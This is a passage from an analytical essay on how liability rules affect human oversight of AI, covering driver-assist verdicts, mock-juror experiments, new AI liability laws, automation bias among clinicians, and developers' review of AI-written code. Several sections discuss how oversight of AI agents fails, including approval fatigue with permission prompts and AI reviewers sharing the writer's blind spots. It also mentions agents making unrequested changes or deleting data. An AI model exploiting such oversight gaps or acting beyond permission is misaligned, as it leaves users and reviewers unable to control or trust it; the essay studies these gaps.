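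The Tesla verdict counts against a strong version of the claim, in which the nearest human takes nearly all the blame. McGee was pressing the accelerator and had taken his eyes off the road, yet the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla, which designed Autopilot, and ordered the company to pay far more than its share of the compensatory damages. Someone who considered only McGee's control over the car might think the jury blamed him too little, though it still assigned him twice as much fault as Tesla.

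One verdict can't show how juries usually decide. Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, and companies often settle strong claims before trial. The appeal could also change how Tesla's share of the damages compares with its share of the fault. Without the punitive damages, both would be one third.

Experiments on blame have also had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one by Awad and colleagues (2020), in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Similarly, in Miami, the maker owed more than the driver even though the driver was assigned more of the fault.

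### When jurors can't blame the AI

Some people would rather blame the AI than the driver or the maker, but courts can't assign fault to software. To test what happens to that blame, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, an editor gave an author's manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. In another, an AI deleted important business files.

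Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and had them divide the fault again among the other three.

In total, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so in about a quarter of all judgments, and more often when the company had also helped cause the harm. When they had to take this fault away from the AI, they often moved some of it to the victim or the user. Three participants who had given the same first answer in the manuscript case show how differently people did this:

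| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| New answer from one participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| New answer from another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| New answer from the last | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant who answered 10, 55 and 35 gave the AI's whole share to the company. A court would do the same if it treated the AI like an employee, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. The participant who answered 12, 47 and 41 scaled up the three remaining shares to total 100. The participant who answered 25, 30 and 45 blamed the company less than before, even though its AI had just been removed from the case.

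Some of the AI's fault shifted to the victim or user in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. All of these cases count as this "blame leakage" if the company should take over all the AI's fault, but the figure falls to 27% if scaling up everyone's share is acceptable.

The effect on the user, who is closest to an overseer, was smaller than these figures suggest. The user took on some of the AI's fault in 48 of the 97 judgments, but received more than a proportional share of it in only 16, about 4% of all the judgments in the experiment. Some of these changes may also have occurred because people simply changed their minds. The experiment could not rule this out, because no group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

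An overseer who knew of these results might expect slightly more blame than their conduct deserves, but it's unclear whether this would make them check more. Extra blame that falls on careful and careless overseers alike still gives them a reason to prevent accidents. But if it leads jurors to blame people who did check, it weakens a fault rule, because checking no longer protects them. The experiment didn't compare users who had checked the AI's work with users who hadn't, so it can't settle this.

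### When one percentage point changes the bill

Under some rules, one more percentage point of fault can make a large difference. Under the 50% bar, a victim with a $100,000 loss recovers $51,000 if they have 49% of the fault and nothing if they have 50%. Some states impose joint and several liability only on defendants with most of the fault. If the threshold is 51%, the victim did nothing wrong and the other defendant has no money, a company would pay $50,000 of the same loss if it had 50% of the fault and the full $100,000 if it had 51%.

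Jurors who want the victim to receive more money could adjust their findings to get past a threshold. To test whether they do, Nguyen and colleagues taught about two thirds of their participants a rule with a threshold and the rest only rules without one. Everyone then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed what each party might have to pay.

People rarely crossed a threshold: they did so in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) when they had learned about one and in 3 of 131 (2.3%) when they hadn't. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together, they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, which was significant but could plausibly be as small as 0.3 points.

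Some of the changes look deliberate. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming, with no basis in the case description, that the company had given the user reason to believe the data would be safe. Nobody who explained such a change mentioned the money.

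The test was weaker for some rules because many participants' initial judgments were not near a threshold. For the 50% bar, only 40% of judgments initially put the victim's fault between 50% and 70%. Real jurors may also adjust their findings more than the participants did. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault in states where doing so would prevent victims from recovering any damages, though those states could differ in other ways.

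A fault threshold matters most to overseers when they are also the ones injured. A driver with 67% of the fault and $100,000 in injuries would recover $33,000 under pure comparative negligence and nothing under a 50% bar. If jurors rarely adjust their findings, such drivers can't count on sympathy to lower their share of fault enough to recover. In principle, the bar gives them more reason to watch the road, but it may add little for drivers who already risk serious injury.

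Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. They want to protect victims when blame moves from a company to a user with little money. But the rule would also make a careless radiologist pay a bankrupt software maker's share of the damages, which would give radiologists a strong reason to check carefully and perhaps a reason to avoid the software.

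### Rules that fix fault in advance

Legislators have begun to settle some of these questions before accidents happen. The table's last column is inferred, because nobody appears to have measured how these laws affect overseers' checking.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it does | Likely effect on the overseer's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Makes companies strictly liable for harm from defective software, including AI | Small at first; less checking if victims stop suing overseers, more if makers add better monitoring |
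| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims over AI | None; each country's own negligence law still applies |
| Colorado's relative-fault provision | Enacted in 2026 | Divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases | Indirect, through the employer |
| California's bar on the autonomy defence | In force since 1 January 2026 | Stops people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously | Preserves the incentive to check |
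| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | Protects users of authorised self-driving cars from prosecution for how the car drives | Less watching, by design |

Under the EU directive, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the AI's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

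A third party's mistake also doesn't reduce what a maker owes a victim. If a defect makes an AI miss a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient can still claim the full loss from the maker, so the patient's lawyer may have less reason to pursue the radiologist. But the maker can pay less if the injured person was at fault, so an injured driver who was supposed to be watching the road has more to lose than the radiologist does.

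Colorado's provision covers claims under the state's anti-discrimination law when an automated system materially influenced an important decision. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Suppose a bank's loan officer approves an AI's discriminatory recommendation. The bank may have to pay part of the damages, which would give it a reason to train the officer, allow more time for each application or start reviewing decisions. Whether the officer checks more carefully depends on what the bank does.

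Under California's law, an overseer can still argue that the maker was at fault or that the error was unforeseeable, but not that the AI acted on its own and nobody is to blame. This restriction may affect the arguments jurors hear more than their own views, since participants in Nguyen's experiment blamed the AI without any lawyer suggesting it. Some then moved that blame to the user.

The UK has addressed the moral crumple zone most directly. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. They must stay fit to take over, and they can lose this protection if they don't respond in time to a signal to do so. Vasquez would not have qualified, because Uber's system was still in development and she had to monitor it continuously.

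Drivers with this protection will probably watch the road less, since they no longer have a legal duty to do so. That need not make the car more dangerous if it can drive safely without them and gives enough warning before they have to take over. But a driver who has spent an hour reading may take a while to work out what is happening, with or without legal protection.

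## Clinicians: liability for following or overriding the AI

When a doctor overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong, the AI's advice becomes evidence against the doctor. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images. A patient suing over a missed brain bleed can then show the jury both the software's mark and the radiologist's report calling the scan normal.

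Jurors find missed abnormalities hard to excuse even without an AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, laypeople can see it too. It is then hard to persuade them to forgive a trained radiologist for missing it. If an AI pointed out the abnormality before the radiologist signed the report, the miss looks even worse.

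Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI may be liable for a misdiagnosis, while one who rejects correct advice may be liable for disregarding available information. If courts punish one of these mistakes more heavily, doctors have a reason to risk the other.

### The safest choice in court

Suppose an AI recommends one of two drug doses, and the wrong dose would cause $100,000 of harm either way. An injured patient would win 75% of cases in which the doctor overrode right advice, but only 50% of those in which the doctor followed wrong advice. A doctor who pays the damages personally then faces these expected penalties:

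| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | $0 | $50,000 |
| The doctor overrides it | $75,000 | $0 |

If the doctor thinks the AI is right with probability p, overriding costs $75,000 × p on average and following costs $50,000 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

p = 50,000/(50,000 + 75,000) = 0.4.

A doctor who cares only about money therefore overrides the AI when it seems less than 40% likely to be right, and otherwise follows it. The patient would be better off if the doctor switched at 50%, since both mistakes do the same harm. Between 40% and 50%, the doctor follows the AI even though its dose is probably wrong, because following it carries less legal risk.

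Doubling the damages wouldn't change this switching point, which depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. But most doctors also care about their patients. Suppose harming a patient, by either mistake, feels as bad to the doctor as losing $25,000. This doctor would switch at 50% without liability, at about 43% with the penalties in the table, and at about 42% with double the damages, so more liability makes them more deferential.

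Liability can also make the doctor check more. A doctor who considers only the money and believes the AI is 80% likely to be right will follow it, at an expected cost of $10,000. A blood test that settled the question would save that $10,000, or $20,000 if the damages doubled. So liability encourages doctors to check when a check can settle the question, and to defer to the AI when they have to decide while still unsure.

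False alarms are the worst case, because following one has almost no consequences for the doctor. A radiologist who isn't convinced by the AI's mark can order another scan, which somebody else pays for and which seldom leads to a lawsuit. The switching point is then close to zero, so the radiologist gains nothing by looking harder at the first image, and the safest policy is to order a scan for every mark, however doubtful.

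### What mock jurors punish

The 75% and 50% in the example are close to what Michael Bernstein and colleagues found in their study of mock jurors, published in NEJM AI in June 2025. Participants considered the lung cancer case and another in which a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to five versions of the cases. One version left out AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

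| What jurors learned about the brain bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a known share of its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

An AI that agreed with the radiologist helped the defence only a little, while one that disagreed hurt it much more. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and says that once they know it makes mistakes, they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

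Telling jurors the error rate could therefore make it safer to overrule an AI, but it also helps excuse radiologists who relied on one. In the bleed case, a radiologist who accepted the AI's all-clear would lose half the time if the jury didn't know the error rate, and a third of the time if it did. Disclosing the rate thus gives radiologists less reason to check scans the AI has cleared.

Radiologists can also reduce their risk of liability by reading the scan before they see the AI's result and again afterward. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had overridden an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. 74.7% (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

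If 52.9% replaces the 75% in the dose example, the doctor switches at about 49%, very close to what is best for the patient. This assumes that reading first doesn't change how jurors treat a doctor who follows wrong advice, which the experiment didn't test.

Even with two readings, just over half of the jurors sided against the radiologist. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird expects patients to face unnecessary tests as a result, and the anxiety that comes with them.

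Treatment advice has a similar but weaker effect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans about a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the usual dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. People rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

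In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans in 2023. They also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the court.

| Who judged the doctor | Usual dose, AI agreed | Usual dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
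|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Americans, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| Germans, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

In 2020, doctors were rated 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose they gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the usual dose raised their rating by less, 0.68 points. In 2023, the AI's agreement raised Americans' ratings of the doctor by only 0.42 points. The wording of the question had changed slightly, so the drop may not mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

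Every group was hardest on the doctor who rejected an AI's advice to give the usual dose. A good doctor sometimes has to reject that advice, for instance after noticing something about a patient that makes the usual dose dangerous. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants in the newer study rated accepting and rejecting the advice as about equally reasonable. But these ratings were based on a short written case, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate.

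### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Doctors also defer to AI when no lawsuit is possible. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

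The radiologists' decisions had no consequences, so fear of being sued can't explain these results. Wrong suggestions were also far more common in Dratsch's experiment than they would be with a real product. Dratsch told Medical Xpress (2023) that making users feel accountable for their decisions could help reduce automation bias. Experiments on accountability give this some support, but they mostly tested students.

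Experience gave more protection in a 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 cases with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without the AI, though there were probably only three of them.

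Cancers that an AI misses may be more dangerous than its false alarms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English health service's breast screening programme. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the AI's 14 false alarms, they correctly cleared more cases with the AI, 39% instead of 21%.

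Both changes would also occur if readers had become less willing to report cancer in the second round, so the lack of AI alerts may not explain the whole drop. Fear of liability is an unlikely explanation because the readings were only a test.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors.

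In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with similar training received the same mix of right and wrong advice from a newer model. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice.

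Such a traffic light could also affect a lawsuit, because a doctor who followed advice that three other models had marked as doubtful would find it harder to blame the AI. If patients then won 75% of these cases instead of 50%, the doctor in the dose example would switch at 50%, as the patient would want.

Some doctors defer too little to AI. Sánchez also reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Legal pressure to follow the AI might have improved these doctors' answers, but it would do the most harm where doctors notice things the AI can't.

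Deference may also erode skill, as endoscopy research cited by Shaw and Nave suggests. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop. But if the doctors' skill declined, they became less able to tell when to override the AI.

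### Sharing the reading in Sweden

A large Swedish trial shows that people and AI can successfully share a checking task. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of screening nearly 106,000 women for breast cancer. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored each mammogram's risk, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

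| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI method wasn't substantially worse, and it did. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by about 44%.

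This is much stronger evidence than the small reading experiments, because the women were real patients and the AI's mistakes occurred naturally. But the trial measured the whole system's performance, not how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught. Suppose the AI marked 80 of every 100 cancers and radiologists confirmed 72 of those. To reach the trial's 80.5%, they would need to find only 8.5 of the 20 cancers the AI missed, or less than 45%.

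The trial didn't vary anyone's liability. Sweden compensates most injured patients through no-fault insurance that health care providers pay for, so the radiologists had little money at stake. The good results came from dividing the reading better, so that the second radiologist spent time on the women most likely to have cancer.

### Does the bill reach the doctor?

Even in countries where patients often sue, doctors rarely pay the damages themselves. American doctors usually have malpractice insurance, which pays for their lawyers and for any settlement or judgment up to a limit, commonly $1 million per claim. Premiums depend largely on the doctor's specialty and location, so one bad reading may not raise them much.

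Suppose a patient wins $500,000, the insurer pays it all, and the doctor's premium rises by $5,000 a year for five years. The doctor pays $25,000 in total, so α is effectively 0.05 even if the court found the doctor entirely at fault. In the dose example, the blood test that was worth $10,000 to an uninsured doctor is worth only $500 to this one.

Insurance reduces both penalties in the table by the same proportion, so a doctor who cares only about money still switches at 40%. Insurance removes most of this doctor's reason to check and doesn't make them less deferential. The doctor who also cares about patients would now switch at about 49%, because the insured penalties are small compared with that concern. Whether insurance makes oversight better or worse therefore depends partly on what else motivates the doctor.

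Employment further shields doctors from the financial loss, because a hospital generally has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs. Many American doctors, however, work as independent contractors and carry their own insurance. In England, the health service pays claims over the work of its hospital doctors. Employers are better placed than insurers to respond to these losses by improving checking, because they control how their doctors work.

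A lawsuit affects the doctor mostly through strain and a possible entry in the national database that American hospitals consult before hiring. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, so insurance evidently doesn't remove that fear.

### Patients who could not sue

The best evidence on what this fear does to medical care comes from the US military. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), used a rule that prevented active-duty patients from suing over negligent treatment at military hospitals. The patients' family members could sue over treatment at the same hospitals, and everyone could sue over treatment at civilian hospitals.

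NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study by Frakes and Gruber, who used records for nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Active-duty patients could sue over care at off-base hospitals but not at base hospitals. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients treated in the two settings, using other patients to adjust for differences between the hospitals. They also tracked active-duty patients who moved to off-base hospitals when base hospitals closed. In both comparisons, hospital care cost around 5% less when patients couldn't sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, and there was no evidence of more deaths or readmissions.

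The doctors on those bases would not have paid the damages themselves, because federal law made the government the defendant, but the possibility of a claim still seems to have changed their behaviour. Doctors might therefore keep much of their legal caution even if an AI maker promised to pay for its software's mistakes, as long as patients could still name the doctors in a complaint.

The extra tests in the study didn't measurably improve patients' health, but they leave a record that a doctor can show to a court. Frakes and Gruber couldn't observe whether the threat of a lawsuit also made doctors read each result more closely. Active-duty patients are healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be on a salary, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

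### Who answers now

Most legal systems still treat the clinician as the decision-maker. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* finds that traditional doctrine holds clinicians liable and that the law is unclear about how to divide liability among clinicians, developers and hospitals. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* described courts as reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in health care.

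Doctors are divided over who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The American Medical Association's proposed liability shield goes further than sharing responsibility. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that automation bias can weaken doctors' ability to oversee AI.

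In a September 2026 article cited by Sánchez, Daniel Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals over doctors' misuse of AI.

Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and to have a reason other than that the AI made it. Asking for reasons only when doctors reject a recommendation could discourage them from doing so, since Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer AI answers when only rejections took extra work. With these records, a court could also distinguish a doctor who considered the recommendation and disagreed from one who ignored it.

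However, the switching point in the dose example is useful only to a doctor who knows roughly how often the AI is right, and individual doctors see too few cases to find out. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. An independent evaluation then found that the model missed two thirds of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. A hospital can measure these rates from its own records and show them to its doctors and, in a lawsuit, to a jury.

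## Software developers who approve AI-written code

Programmers who approve faulty code rarely face a jury, though doctors who miss a tumour may. When an AI-written change breaks a program, the programmer's employer or the project that accepted the change usually decides who is responsible. Most of their rules build on an older custom in which an *author* proposes a change to the shared code, a *reviewer* reads it, and one of them *merges* it into the program. If an AI agent wrote the code, the author is the person who instructed the agent and submitted the result.

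### Three policies

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, certify each change by adding a "Signed-off-by" line. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document, only a human may add this line, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The rule came out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers, the people who accept changes into the kernel, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

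Contributors who take full responsibility for a change to the Linux kernel mainly risk their reputation and the maintainers' willingness to read their next change. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires them to understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and maintainers may reject work that falls short without reviewing it in detail. The kernel's licence disclaims all warranties, so a company that loses data to a bug is unlikely to recover its losses from the contributor.

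Amazon's requirements are less clear. After outages on its retail site in early March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes (relayed in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*). Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV reports that roughly 335 systems are affected.

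Amazon also says that only one of the outages involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered the error.

AI makers' terms leave most of the risk with customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses must evaluate the AI's output and decide where it needs human review. Anthropic supplies the output "as is" and limits its liability to the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its coding agent Claude Code on individual plans, make users responsible for all the agent's actions and limit Anthropic's liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. If that limit holds in court, a developer who pays $20 a month and loses $50,000 when the agent deletes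 a database could recover at most $120, which makes α, the developer's share of the loss, about 0.998.

Intellectual property is an exception. Anthropic promises to defend paying business customers against claims that the AI's output infringes someone's rights, and the limit doesn't apply to that promise. But the promise doesn't cover uses that the customer knew, or reasonably should have known, were infringing. This resembles the rule that makes the maker pay unless the user was careless, and it gives developers some reason to look for copied code.

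### More changes in the same six hours

None of these policies gives a reviewer more time. Suppose a reviewer can spend six hours a day reading changes. With 10 changes a day, they can spend 36 minutes on each. If AI raises the number to 60, they have six minutes for each, but they are still just as liable for a missed error.

To illustrate how review time could affect the catch rate, suppose that 5% of changes contain a serious defect and that a reviewer has a 1 − e^(−t/12) chance of finding it in t minutes. With this made-up formula, the first few minutes help a lot, and each additional minute helps less than the one before.

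| Changes per day | Minutes per change | Chance of finding a defect | Defects missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 95% | 0.025 |
| 12.5 | 28.8 | 91% | 0.057 |
| 60 | 6 | 39% | 1.82 |

Going from 10 changes to 60 multiplies the missed defects by 73, because there are six times as many defects and the reviewer is about 12 times as likely to miss each one. The reviewer may have good reason to spend longer on every change but has no time left, and a larger α wouldn't add more. The customs clerk, by contrast, stopped checking when a check was no longer worth the effort.

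More liability could still lead the reviewer to refuse some of the work or sort it by risk. If the 10 riskiest changes contained 80% of the defects, spending all six hours on them would catch 2.28 of the day's three defects on average, compared with 1.18 from spending six minutes on every change. But the reviewer would then have to approve the other 50 changes unread or hold them back.

Researchers and companies have measured increases much smaller than sixfold. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites a study in which organisations using one coding agent merged 26% more changes than those without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a similar figure, about 25%, for business users who let the agent work without asking for permission at each step. In the table's middle row, an increase of that size more than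 doubles the missed defects. Both percentages count changes regardless of length, so they may understate the extra reading. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) describes companies that can generate far more software than they can easily review.

Correcting a mistake also adds to the time spent reviewing. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent for a correction they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. A reviewer who has 36 minutes for a change and asks for two corrections must read the code three times, with an average of only 12 minutes for each reading.

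### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers did much of their oversight before the AI agent wrote any code. They listed things it must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and split the work into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

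Many of the developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the finished code. They assumed that the AI agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed a summary of the changes. Some also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

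Developers varied how closely they checked the code, partly according to who would rely on it. One approved every line because colleagues' decisions in meetings depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent write his own code without approving each step, but checks its work by hand when it reviews a colleague's change for him. These accounts fit the accountability experiments, in which people put more effort into whatever they expected to justify. But interviews can't measure how many more errors the careful readers catch.

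In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of silent defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The shorter time is close to the six minutes that the overloaded reviewer has for each change. But the longer time includes the work of fixing the defect, so the difference can't show how much an extra minute of reading would help.

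What people checked also mattered. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second half, but more of those checks revealed the defect and more people understood what they had found. Practice may explain some of the improvement. If the feedback helped, an employer could try giving similar feedback without changing anyone's liability.

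Coding agents can also ask for permission before they run a command or modify a file. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. A careful user would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to Hyrax, a vendor's blog that relays Anthropic's results, people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such lapses to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but people who reach 50 requests may also differ from those who stop earlier. Anthropic also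 has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells the agent that the classifier lets run for longer.

Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to examine a plan more closely than a single command. But some users probably rejected plans because they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Reading a plan carefully also protects users only if the agent then follows it, and many of the developers interviewed assumed that it would.

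### When the author alone answers

If only the author is responsible for a change, responsibility falls on the person who decides how much code to generate. Otherwise, authors can create work for other people with little effort of their own. Suppose a change is worth $30 to a project, and takes $5 worth of the author's time to generate and $36 worth of a reviewer's time to read. An author who wants the credit may submit it, although the review alone costs $6 more than the change is worth.

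The *Tool-Generated Content Policy* of KiCad, a circuit-design software project, states that a change should always be worth at least the effort of reviewing it. The Linux kernel's rules likewise state that anyone who uses AI to find and fix bugs must try to reproduce each non-trivial bug and must test the fix, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports.

These rules should lead authors to submit less code and check it better, but that is conjecture, as nobody appears to have compared the defects that reach projects with and without the rules. Dissanayake's participants had no second reviewer to rely on and still missed most of the silent defects. They had little at stake, so the result doesn't rule out that responsibility makes people check more carefully. However, some of them accepted code they didn't fully understand, and sole responsibility wouldn't give them the knowledge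 they lacked.

### When an author and a reviewer share the duty

A second reader can help a great deal if both read carefully. If each independently finds 60% of defects, only 16% get past both. But if each relies on the other and finds only 35%, about 42% get past both, slightly more than the 40% that one careful reader would miss. Researchers have measured this drop in effort, called social loafing, in other kinds of checking, but apparently not among developers who share responsibility for AI-written code.

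Amazon's reported sign-off rule could also concentrate code review on a few senior engineers. If six junior engineers each send 10 changes a day to the same senior engineer, that engineer has 60 to review, and six hours of reviewing would allow only six minutes for each. The senior engineer probably recognises more defects than the juniors do, but has little time to find them. The juniors may also check their work less because they know someone more experienced has to approve it. Amazon has not published measurements of either effect.

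### When an AI reviewer joins

Software companies increasingly use a second AI to review what the first one wrote. An AI reviewer can read 60 changes as closely as 10, but it may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this with a formula from older research on software reliability. For a given task, let b be the chance that the first AI introduces a flaw and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of tasks that end with an undetected flaw is then

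average(b) × average(t) + Cov(b, t).

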